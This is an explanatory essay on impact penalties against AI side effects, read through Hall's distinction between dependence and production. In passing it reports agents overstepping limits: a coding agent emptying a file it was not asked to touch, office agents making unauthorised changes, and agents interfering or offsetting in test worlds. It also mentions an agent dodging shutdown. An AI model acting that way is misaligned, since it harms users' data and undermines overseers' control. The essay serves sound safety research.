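# Counterfactual dependence and causal production in measuring an AI agent's impact

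## Side effects, penalties and two questions about causes

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed the world from some comparison state. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to deal with side effects, the unrequested damage that an agent does while pursuing a goal that doesn't take that damage into account. To compute a penalty, the designer must first decide which changes count as caused by the agent. Philosophers have at least two accounts of causation, which agree in most everyday cases but disagree in some that software agents encounter.

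### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration, a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An agent whose objective covers only one feature of a large environment will accept any amount of damage to the rest for a tiny gain on the task.

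Some tasks require destruction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but an agent can avoid breaking the vase by taking a little longer to cross the room, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective did not require.

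Agents built on language models now do this with files and emails. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to append one file to another, renumber the lines, and make sure that running the script twice would not append the same content again. One agent met the last condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to modify. Across the benchmark, frontier agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues searched for tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm and kept the best 150 of 1,046, so the second figure doesn't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

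The rate was lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket requests, each containing a trap, such as two emails with the same subject line. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also changed something it had no authority to change. Most of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%.

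### Why anyone would penalise impact

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step *t*, it observes the state *sₜ*, a description of its environment, and picks an action *aₜ*. It then receives a reward *r(sₜ, aₜ)*, and the environment moves to a new state *sₜ₊₁*, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The noop is the action of doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

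The reward *r* is hard to write down. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split it into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The designer has thought about the task, so the first part tends to be roughly right. The designer makes mistakes in the second part because it has to cover whatever can happen outside the task. People have already mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. Penalising change is therefore a coarse substitute for the part of the reward that the designer could not write.

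Krakovna described the aim on AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". Even if the agent does not do exactly what people want, it may at least avoid a catastrophe, and a general rule such as "change little" may be easier to state than the whole of human values. She conceded in the same interview that a measure of impact that makes no reference to human preferences probably can't be useful. Suppose an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is a loss only if the owner needed that particular water, which we can't determine from the physical change alone.

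### The general penalty

Krakovna and colleagues give a formula that covers most proposals. At every step the agent receives

*r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)*

where *sₜ₊₁* is the state the agent has actually reached, *s′ₜ₊₁* is the baseline (the state against which the designer measures change), and *d* is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the gap between those two states into a number. The scale *β*, which Lindner and colleagues write as λ, sets how much a unit of deviation costs in units of task reward.

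Suppose the path through the vase earns the agent 2 more than the path around it, the omelette earns 50, and either mess has a deviation of 1. With any *β* between 2 and 50, the agent goes around the vase and still makes the omelette. At 1 it would break the vase, and at 60 it would not make the omelette. So a single term can separate the side effect from the intended effect if *β* is in the right range. Krakovna and colleagues chose *β* by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each of their small simulated test worlds. They kept whichever value scored best on a second function, hidden from the agent, that recorded what the designers really wanted. A designer who had such a function for the real world would have little need for a penalty.

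The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalised for. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is penalised for every change, whatever its source. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this gives it a reason to resist the natural course of events and the actions of other people. They suggested comparing instead with the future that would have followed if the agent had acted very passively, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. Most later work builds on this idea, with a noop at every step as the passive behaviour.

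"Doing nothing" is simple to define in a simulated grid of squares and much harder to define elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that suddenly stopping is quite a drastic action for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

The deviation measure determines how large a penalty a given gap receives. It might count the files that differ between two states, or the situations the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The penalty also depends on how the state is described, since a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a change at every instant.

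Designers can choose the baseline and the measure separately, and it helps to distinguish them because they fail in different ways. With a poor measure, an agent that has broken one vase may get no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. A finer measure fixes that, but no measure will detect a harm that the baseline also contains, because there is no difference to measure. Krakovna and colleagues give an example against their own proposal. An agent is driving on a winding road, so at any moment a noop would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty for the spill is zero, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

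### One archive, two questions

The coffee case is a bit contrived, since nobody would seriously propose a crash as the standard for good driving, but the same thing happens with a baseline that looks sensible. For example, an agent tidying a company's storage deletes a customer archive at 10:00, though nobody asked it to touch the archive. A scheduled job would have deleted the same archive at 10:05.

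The agent's action made a difference for five minutes, until 10:05, when the scheduled job would have deleted the archive anyway. But it was the agent that deleted the archive, and there was nothing left to delete when the job ran.

The philosopher Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that these questions concern two different relations. The first is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The second is production, in which one event brings about another, and he admits that it is much harder to define. Most cases involve both. Without the waiting job, the agent would have produced the loss and the loss would have depended on the agent. With the job waiting, the agent still produces the loss, but the loss no longer depends on the agent. There can also be dependence without production, as when an agent disables a safeguard that would have stopped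 somebody else's deletion.

A penalty can't stay neutral between the two, because it has to assign some number to the deletion at 10:00. Suppose the designer uses a noop baseline and inspects the storage at noon. The archive is missing in both the actual world and the baseline, so the penalty is zero. That result can be defended because the customer is no worse off at noon than if the agent had stayed idle, but one can also object that the agent destroyed data without instructions and may not even have known about the job. The benchmark behind *Task Success Is Not Enough* would flag the deletion regardless of what would have happened without the agent, because its scoring program compares the changes the agent itself made with those the user authorised.

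### Structural equations and the but-for test

Counterfactual dependence is precise enough to compute by hand. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened but for that cause, which lawyers call the but-for test. Dependence is usually written in structural equations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as currently the most popular way to connect causes with claims about what would have happened.

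The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a forest fire with three variables:

- *L* is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't.
- *MD* is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if he doesn't.
- *FF* is 1 if the forest burns and 0 if it doesn't.

Factors outside the model fix *L* and *MD*, and in the actual case both are 1. Halpern considers two equations for the third variable, *FF*. If the fire needs both the lightning and the match, *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*), the smaller of the two values. If either is enough, *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*), the larger.

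These equations run in one direction only. The lightning and the match determine whether there is a fire, but putting out the fire does not undo the lightning. This makes it possible to compute an intervention by replacing one variable's equation with a constant, leaving the other equations unchanged, and solving again. Halpern writes [*L* ← 0] *FF* = 0 for the claim that, with *L* set to 0, there is no fire. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and an intervention that gives the event some other value would prevent the outcome.

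In the version where the fire needs both the lightning and the match, both occur, so *FF* = min(1, 1) = 1 and the forest burns. If *L* is set to 0, *MD* stays at 1 because the match does not depend on the lightning, and *FF* = min(0, 1) = 0. There is no fire, so the lightning was a but-for cause. Setting *MD* to 0 instead shows that the match was one too. In the other version, setting *L* to 0 gives *FF* = max(0, 1) = 1, so the forest burns even without the lightning.

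| Intervention | *L* | *MD* | *FF* if both are needed | *FF* if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *L* to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *MD* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column neither the lightning nor the match passes the test on its own, though the forest certainly burned because of something.

A noop baseline is an intervention of this kind. The designer replaces the agent's action with a noop, leaves the world's other equations unchanged and works out the resulting state. The deviation measure then quantifies how the actual state differs from that one. In a deterministic world, a change that fails the but-for test appears in both states, so the agent is not penalized for it.

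The archive case can be modeled the same way. Let *A* be 1 if the agent deletes the archive at 10:00, *J* be 1 if the job runs at 10:05, and *G* be 1 if the archive is gone at noon. Then *G* = max(*A*, *J*). Setting *A* to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the agent's deletion fails the test. The job's run fails it for the same reason.

But this is the same equation as in the second forest fire, where the lightning and the match had equal roles. The agent and the job did not, because the agent deleted the archive first. Halpern illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle can't represent whose rock hit it, so Halpern adds variables for that. Halpern and Pass (2025) restate the remedy in general terms in *Causality Without Causal Models*,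 where a cause need only pass the but-for test while some other fact that was true in the actual situation is held fixed. In the bottle example, the fixed fact is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The corresponding fact for the archive is that the 10:05 job deleted nothing. With that held fixed, the archive would have survived without the agent's command.

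## Dependence and production as two concepts of causation

The agent's deletion of the archive passes the but-for test if we hold fixed the fact that the 10:05 job deleted nothing. Many philosophers have hoped that some repair of this kind would turn counterfactual dependence into a full account of causation. Hall thinks no repair will, because people's ordinary assumptions about causes describe two different relations.

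He discusses causation between particular events, and he counts every contributor as a cause, however dull. A complete list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen in the air, even though anyone asked about the fire would mention only the lightning. So a theory is not mistaken merely because it counts the Big Bang as a cause of today's snowfall.

### Five assumptions about causes

Hall's argument uses five theses, all of which he thinks are true:

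- *Transitivity*: whatever causes one of an event's causes is itself a cause of that event.
- *Locality*: a sequence of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, connects every cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: the laws of nature and the internal character of a process settle its causal structure. If an exact copy of an event and all its causes back to some earlier time occurred elsewhere under the same laws, the copied causes would cause the copied event, whatever was going on around them.
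- *Dependence*: if two events are wholly distinct and the second would not have happened without the first, the first is a cause of the second.
- *Omissions*: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

According to Hall, Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, while Dependence and Omissions are true of counterfactual dependence. He distinguishes the two concepts because, he argues, no single relation could satisfy all five.

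### Why no single relation fits

The argument starts from the case of Suzy's bottle, in which her throw fails the but-for test because Billy also threw. Theorists who follow David Lewis, the philosopher who began the modern counterfactual tradition, therefore treat dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and they extend their accounts to cover cases with a backup.

Their most plausible additions rely on the first three theses. If the backup process stops early, they can look for a chain in which each event depends on the one before, and use Transitivity to connect the ends. That doesn't work for the bottle, which would have broken even if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air. In that case they can use Locality and require an unbroken path from throw to bottle, or use Intrinsicness and compare Suzy's throw with an identical throw on a day when Billy stayed at home.

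Another option is to count anything that affects the time or manner of the outcome as a cause. Hall rejects this with an example from the philosopher Steve Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer, programmed to make the bottle break exactly when and how it does. Suzy's throw then makes no difference even to the details, but it still breaks the bottle.

Hall then shows that Dependence conflicts with each of the three theses the repairs need. The conflict appears in double prevention, for example when a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have stopped a bombing. The bombing depends on the pilot's shot, so under Dependence the shot is a cause of the bombing.

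Locality then fails, because the dogfight can happen hundreds of miles from the bomber with nothing passing between them. Some philosophers reply that a chain of absences fills the gap, namely the enemy's failure to approach, aim and fire. Hall answers that these absences, if they have a location at all, lie where the enemy would have met the bomber. The bomber might have swerved under attack, so that place need not be on the route it actually flew.

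Intrinsicness fails because whether one event depends on another can be determined by facts outside both. Suppose the enemy was waiting for orders by radio. In one version his base would have told him to attack the bomber, and in the other to come home. The shooting and the bombing are identical in both versions, but the bombing depends on the shooting only in the first. To save Intrinsicness, we would have to list the intentions of the enemy's commanders among the causes of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

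He gives another example for Transitivity. Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window, runs to stop her and trips over a root. If he hadn't run, he wouldn't have tripped, and if he hadn't tripped, he would have stopped her. Dependence and Transitivity together imply that Billy's attempt to stop Suzy helped cause the window to break.

The Omissions thesis leads to similar conflicts. An absence has no intrinsic features that a copy could share, and whether it matters depends on what else was present. In Hall's variation on the bombing story, the pilot's attack provokes the enemy's commanders into ordering any available fighter to destroy the bomber, but the only one available is the one he has just shot down. That fighter's absence lets the bombing succeed, and the pilot caused the absence. By Transitivity, the pilot caused the success, although all he did was provoke a threat and remove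 it with the same shot.

Hall concludes that the five theses must be about more than one relation. He admits that this doesn't show there are exactly two, or that the theses divide where he divides them. But he has a "strong hunch" that causation by omission is nothing more than counterfactual dependence, and he has found no conflict within either group of theses. He therefore adopts two relations as the most conservative working hypothesis.

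The distinction explains some persistent disagreements. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Bennett thought it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the June fire. For Hall, the fire depended on the rain because the rain kept the trees standing, but the rain did not help to produce the fire.

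### A tentative definition of production

Hall thinks dependence needs little further analysis. For production he offers a definition in stages, and the first concerns cases without competing processes.

A set of events that all occur at time *t* is *sufficient* for a later event *e* if the laws guarantee *e* on the supposition that those events occur at *t* and no others do. It is *minimally sufficient* if no proper subset of it is sufficient. When there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at every moment leading up to *e*, Hall takes its members to be the producers of *e* at that moment. He adds a consistency condition, because without it the definition misses some producers and wrongly counts some double preventers as producers. If we trace *e* back to its producers at one o'clock, and then trace each of them back to noon, we must arrive at the same set as when we trace *e* straight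 back to noon.

When both children throw, each throw belongs to its own minimally sufficient set, so this first stage doesn't settle which throw produced the shattering. Hall then uses the simple cases, with only one thrower, as blueprints. When only Suzy throws, the producers of the shattering form a sequence from her arm through the rock's flight to the bottle. The same sequence occurs when Billy throws too, so by Intrinsicness her throw is also a producer in that case. A blueprint for Billy would have to include his rock striking the bottle, which doesn't happen when both throw. Finally, by Transitivity, anything that produces a producer of an event also produces that event.

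The same reasoning applies to the archive. On a day without the scheduled job, the agent's command leads to storage system operations that erase the files, and the same sequence occurred on the day with the job. So on Hall's definition too, the agent produced the erasure and the job did not.

On Hall's definition, an omission can neither produce nor be produced, which matters for anything described as a loss. If nothing at all happened at *t*, then, on modest assumptions about the laws, nothing would happen later either. The empty set of events is therefore sufficient for any absence, so no event can be a necessary member of a sufficient set for one. The agent may have produced the erasing of the archive, which is an event, but on this definition it did not produce the archive's absence at noon.

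Another difficulty is that the sequences in the blueprint and the actual case never match perfectly, since Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and Hall leaves open how close the match has to be. He assumes deterministic laws, no backward causation and no action across a gap in time. The verdict can also change with the level of description. If a device fires only when it receives two signals, both signals seem to produce the firing, but a finer description may show that one merely blocks something that would have blocked the other. Hall accepts that either answer can be right, depending on the level. The same could happen with software. A command that appears in a log of the agent's actions as deleting a file might, in a finer description, only release a lock that was holding back another process.

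Hall says he is "much more confident" of the distinction than of this definition. He offers the definition mainly to show that production need not be treated as a primitive.

### Attempts to keep one relation

An obvious objection is that having two concepts of causation sacrifices too much simplicity. Hall replies that it makes sense to look for a single concept first, just as it makes sense to look for lost keys first in the well-lit part of a room, but that this is no evidence that there is only one concept.

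A defender of the counterfactual account can also hold that prevention and omission are plainly causal, and so give up the theses that causation is local, intrinsic and transitive. Kistler's survey *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) lists this as one of three current responses to the conflict and associates it with the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. The best support for this response comes from science. In the standard account of how some genes switch on, a molecule triggers the gene by stopping a repressor from blocking it, and it would be strange to deny that this is causation.

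Backups remain a problem, and a defender of dependence can respond by holding facts fixed, as Halpern does with Billy's rock. Abrams objects in *Productive Causation* that the answer then varies with the facts the modeller chooses to hold fixed, which is odd for a relation in nature. Hall could add that some uses of causation need more than dependence. An electron now and an electron a second ago are stages of one particle only if the earlier stage helped to produce the later one. If the earlier stage had merely prevented something that would have prevented the later one, they would be stages of two different electrons.

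Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, try to combine the two relations by treating dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary. This is possible because they define production more broadly than Hall does, allowing absences as links in the chain. The pilot's shot therefore produces the bombing through the enemy's failure to attack, and every case of dependence is also a case of production. Their definition also takes timing into account, so Billy's rock produces nothing because it arrives after the bottle has broken.

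If production were enough for causation, too many events would still count as causes. In an example Beckers and Vennekens take from Hall's later work, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives anyway. The flip is part of the process that brought the train in, but leaving the switch alone would have started another process with the same result. They therefore call an event a cause only if it produced the outcome and its absence would not also have produced the outcome.

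By this test the agent caused the loss of the archive, because the 10:05 job would have run whatever the agent did. If the job had instead been set to run only when the agent left the archive alone, leaving it alone would also have produced the loss. The agent's deletion would then no longer count as a cause, unless there was a real chance of the job failing. That detail of the schedule does not seem to change what the agent did at 10:00.

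Hall could also reply that a chain with absences in it is neither local nor intrinsic, so what the combination calls "production" lacks most of what he meant by the word. According to Beckers and Vennekens, though, Hall adopted the two-concept view because he could not find a compromise, and he dropped it in 2007.

For Kistler, an ordinary claim such as "Bob's coughing caused Carol's waking" is true because a physical process links the two particular events, and because coughing is the type of event that makes a difference to waking. He distinguishes this from pluralism, since "caused" has one meaning here and both components make the claim true. The account also handles backups. Deleting generally makes a difference to whether archives survive, and a process ran from the agent's command to the erasure, so the command caused the erasure even though a backup job was waiting. Omissions fit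 less well because they lack the process. Kistler reads claims about them as information about what would have happened, often combined with a norm, such as a promise to water someone's plants. Hall could fairly answer that this treats omissions as he does, as dependence without production.

### What people say when asked

Hall relies on judgments about cases, and psychologists have collected such judgments from people with no theory to defend. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) reviews several of these studies. In a 2005 experiment by Walsh and Sloman, two people throw rocks at a bottle and one rock reaches it first. The vast majority of participants named only the person who threw that rock as the cause, as production would predict.

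The results for dependence without production are mixed. In a 2009 experiment by Chang, somebody removes a barrier in front of a train, which rolls on and knocks over a house of cards. On average, participants rated that person as a cause at over 6 on a 7-point scale. In an experiment by Walsh and Sloman, two people set out to remove a barrier between a marble and a coin, and only one succeeded. Most participants said that neither had caused the coin to land heads. Lombrozo points out that the two studies asked their questions differently and that only the second included a backup. The backup matters because the coin would presumably have landed heads without the person who succeeded, so that person was neither a producer nor a but-for cause.

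Lombrozo's own experiments varied dependence and physical connection separately, in stories about people, artifacts and biological traits. She also varied whether participants thought of the events in terms of goals and functions or in terms of mechanisms. When they thought about goals, their judgments followed dependence, and physical connection had relatively little effect. Both factors affected their judgments when they thought about mechanisms.

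So people respond to both relations, and the weight they give each one can shift. That fits Hall's view, but a single concept that draws on two kinds of evidence would give much the same pattern, and Lombrozo ends by proposing one theory to explain both effects. Beckers and Vennekens likewise support a combined concept by citing experiments on physical events by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), who argue that causal judgments are always about difference-making, and that a cause can make a difference to whether or how an outcome occurs. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* reports that some philosophers and psychologists infer that people use several mechanisms. It also reports that people's causal judgments change with intentions and broken norms, which neither of Hall's relations includes.

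### Whether dependence is causation at all

Abrams accepts that production and dependence are distinct but denies that dependence is a kind of causation. His best argument is that people readily call a producer a cause but hesitate over cases of mere dependence, and many kinds of dependence are not causal. If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, their death depends on the gardener's failure to water them, and equally on the Queen of England's. Abrams says that neither of them caused it. We blame the gardener because watering the plants was the gardener's duty, which is a matter of responsibility, not causation.

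Hall anticipates the objection and partly agrees, since he finds production the more central notion. He also doesn't mind if others speak of two kinds of causation under one concept, provided they accept that the two need different analyses. But Chang's participants showed little hesitation, averaging over 6 out of 7.

De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, criticise the philosopher Phil Dowe, who analyses causation through physical quantities such as energy, for using everyday judgments inconsistently. They say he rejects rival theories for conflicting with these judgments, but overrules everyday judgments about omissions when they conflict with his own theory. Abrams is open to a similar complaint, though he can reply that he is describing a relation in nature rather than how a word is used.

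De Vreese and Weber consider Hall's method sound but don't claim that he is right, partly because he reports a problem for his own account. If a catcher stops a ball on its way to a window with a second catcher behind her, people tend to say that she saved the window. If there is a brick wall behind her instead, they don't. The window would have survived without her catch in both cases, and its survival is not something she could produce in Hall's sense, so his two relations can't explain the difference. Hall leaves this problem unsolved.

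Hall keeps dependence as a form of causation mainly because of its role in decisions. Suppose you care only that your team wins, and it will certainly win if you sit on the bench but probably lose if you play. You could help to produce a victory only by playing, but you should obviously stay on the bench. Abrams grants the point but says that it concerns dependence, not causation. For someone designing a penalty, this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, since Hall and Abrams agree that dependence should guide the choice.

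Production can still enter through what a person values. If you want to have helped your team win, it makes sense to play. If something awful is going to happen whatever you do, you may care a great deal about not being the one who does it. You still choose by what depends on your choice, but the outcomes now include who produced what. The designer of an impact penalty can also include production in the outcomes. A penalty on the archive's absence at noon doesn't deter an agent that knows about the 10:05 job. If the penalised outcome is "the agent erased the archive", the agent avoids the penalty by leaving the files alone, and the job deletes them five minutes later.

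## Which concept existing impact penalties use

Most published impact penalties compare two states of the world, or two forecasts of it, and penalize the agent for the difference. They have no term for who erased or broke something. The baseline mostly determines which concept of causation such a penalty uses.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is *s₀*, the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues connect it with research on safe exploration, in which an agent learns to return to where it started. With this baseline, an agent that deletes the customer archive is penalized from 10:00 onwards. An agent that does nothing receives the same penalty from 10:05, because the scheduled job has run by then. The idle agent did not produce that loss, and the loss would have happened even if the agent had been switched off.

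The starting-state baseline tests for neither dependence nor production. If the agent could have cancelled the job, the loss depended on its failure to do so, and Hall counts omissions as causes in the dependence sense. But the penalty includes no check on what the agent could have done, and it applies even if a flood destroys the storage. The baseline also gives the agent an incentive to resist what other people do, as Amodei and colleagues warned. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a customer's dish off the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they note that the baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change.

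### Inaction, over different spans

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) compares the actual world with one in which the AI never ran. The agent maximises *u − μR*, where *u* scores the task, *R* measures impact and *μ* weights the impact penalty. The paper caps *u* but not *R*, so that success on the task can't outweigh unlimited disruption. To give the world without the AI a definite probability, the paper imagines that the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* is the event that it doesn't.

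*R* measures how far forecasts of the future differ between *X* and ¬*X*. In one version, the designer picks millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest gap in probability over all combinations *V* of their values:

*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|

Another version measures how much of the later world an ideal observer would have to inspect before the evidence favoured "on" or "off" by ten to one. Armstrong and Levinstein compare forecasts instead of outcomes because small causes can have large effects. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter might swing a close election. Nobody could have predicted this effect, so the two forecasts barely differ and the AI receives almost no penalty.

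Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty applies a but-for test to the AI's whole existence. They note in a footnote that, for simplicity, they condition on the signal being blocked instead of intervening to block it, and the two can give different results. Suppose a power cut blocked the signal and also closed the stock exchange. The forecast given ¬*X* would then include a closed exchange, and the AI would be penalized for an open one that it did nothing to open. Using an unstable gas to block the signal mostly avoids this problem, because hardly anything else depends on the gas.

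Another footnote describes a more troubling problem. People who see the AI fail to start will probably try again. The AI would then do roughly what it would have done the first time, so the comparison would show little difference however large the AI's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein think other techniques could remove such restarts from the forecast, but they don't go into detail.

In a simulated world, the designer can compute the comparison directly. The inaction baseline of Krakovna and colleagues, *sₜ⁽⁰⁾*, is the state at time *t* if the agent had taken the noop at every step since the start. An agent that deletes the archive is then penalized only for the five minutes until the job would have run. This baseline creates an unwanted incentive of its own, which they call offsetting. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back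 to avoid the penalty, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by starting the counterfactual later. Its stepwise inaction baseline, *sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾*, is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then taken the noop. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by putting it back.

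The new baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it eventually breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, which branched off from a state where the vase was already on the belt. To catch such effects, the designer uses inaction rollouts, which simulate the future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues weight the comparison *k* steps ahead by (1 − *γ*)*γᵏ*, where *γ* is a number below 1, so that later steps count for less and the weights add up to 1.

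The archive shows how much the span matters. Let a step last one minute, and let the deviation be 1 whenever the archive exists in one state but not in the other. Without rollouts, the agent pays the full 1 at 10:00, since the archive would have survived that minute. With rollouts, the two futures differ for five steps and agree from 10:05 on, so the penalty is

(1 − *γ*)(1 + *γ* + *γ²* + *γ³* + *γ⁴*) = 1 − *γ⁵*

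which is about 0.05 when *γ* is 0.99. With no job waiting it would be 1. Turner and colleagues compare their rollouts only at a single later moment, and if that moment falls after 10:05, the penalty is zero.

The one-step version matches a test for production here only because the job lies beyond its horizon. If the job were due in the same minute, the penalty would disappear. The agent that puts a vase on the belt is also not penalized for the breakage, although its action started the sequence that broke it. All of these inaction baselines test for dependence, but they differ in how much of the agent's conduct they replace with inaction and in how far into the future they extend.

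### What the agent pays for

Two of the usual deviation measures rest on reachability. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γᵣᴺ*]

where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum runs over all the policies the agent could follow. The discount *γᵣ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. At 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting there.

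The unreachability measure is

*d* = 1 − *R*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*)

and it counts as an effect any loss of the way back to the baseline state. Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s′ₜ*; *s*) − *R*(*sₜ*; *s*), 0)

The measure sums over all *n* states *s* and counts a state as an effect if it has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline.

Suppose a room contains three vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are eight possible states, depending on which vases are intact, and the agent can reach all of them while all three vases are intact. Let *γᵣ* be 1. Unreachability rises to its maximum of 1 when the agent breaks the first vase, so breaking the others adds nothing. Relative reachability is 0.5 after the first vase, since four of the eight states are out of reach, then 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. Relative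 reachability therefore still gives the agent a reason to spare the remaining vases, but a weaker one each time. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the last few would add almost nothing to the penalty.

The attainable utility measure of Turner and colleagues replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble the real task. For each one, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Writing ∅ for the noop, the penalty is

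Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

and it counts as an effect any rise or fall in how well the agent could do at those other goals. They divide it by the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), so that the arbitrary size of the rewards drops out, multiply by a factor *λ*, and subtract the result from the task reward. They count gains as well as losses because an agent that dodges a shutdown ends up more able to earn reward than it would have been. A measure of losses alone would let that pass.

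Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums over sources of value. For relative reachability, the sources are the reachabilities of states, and only decreases count. For attainable utility, they are the best achievable scores under various rewards, and both increases and decreases count. A designer could swap these choices and combine them with any of the baselines.

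Attainable utility with a noop is a but-for test of the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues ran agents in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and as few as five of these were enough for the agent to avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. However, the agent was also penalized for changes in its abilities that involved no damage. When it discounted the future heavily, it received a substantial penalty just for moving, because each step brought some rewards closer and took others further away. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing, so the penalty equalled the whole scaling term. With *λ* above 1, the agent therefore never finished the task.

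Conversely, the penalty can miss an effect that the agent produced and that depended on its action. Suppose the auxiliary rewards concern only what is in the company's storage, and the agent emails the customer list to a stranger. The agent can still earn exactly as much of those rewards as before, so the penalty is zero. A broader set of rewards would make this less likely, but the penalty would still measure changes in how much reward the agent can earn, so it would reflect the leak only if the leak changed that amount.

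### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, a broken vase can't hold flowers. The agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to do a future task that it does not yet know. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the goal is *n* steps away, the task has value *γⁿ*.

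On its own, this reward would make the agent take food away from a hungry person, because some future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the episode began. The real agent gets the task's reward only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the task's value is *γ* raised to the larger of the two agents' distances from the goal. If the real agent is 3 steps away and the reference agent is 5, the value is *γ⁵*, so the real agent gains nothing by being closer than the reference agent. If the real agent is 8 steps away instead, the value falls to *γ⁸*. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is zero whatever the real agent does.

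In deterministic worlds, the result gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in these worlds and with no task reward, no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. They leave the extension to stochastic worlds for later work.

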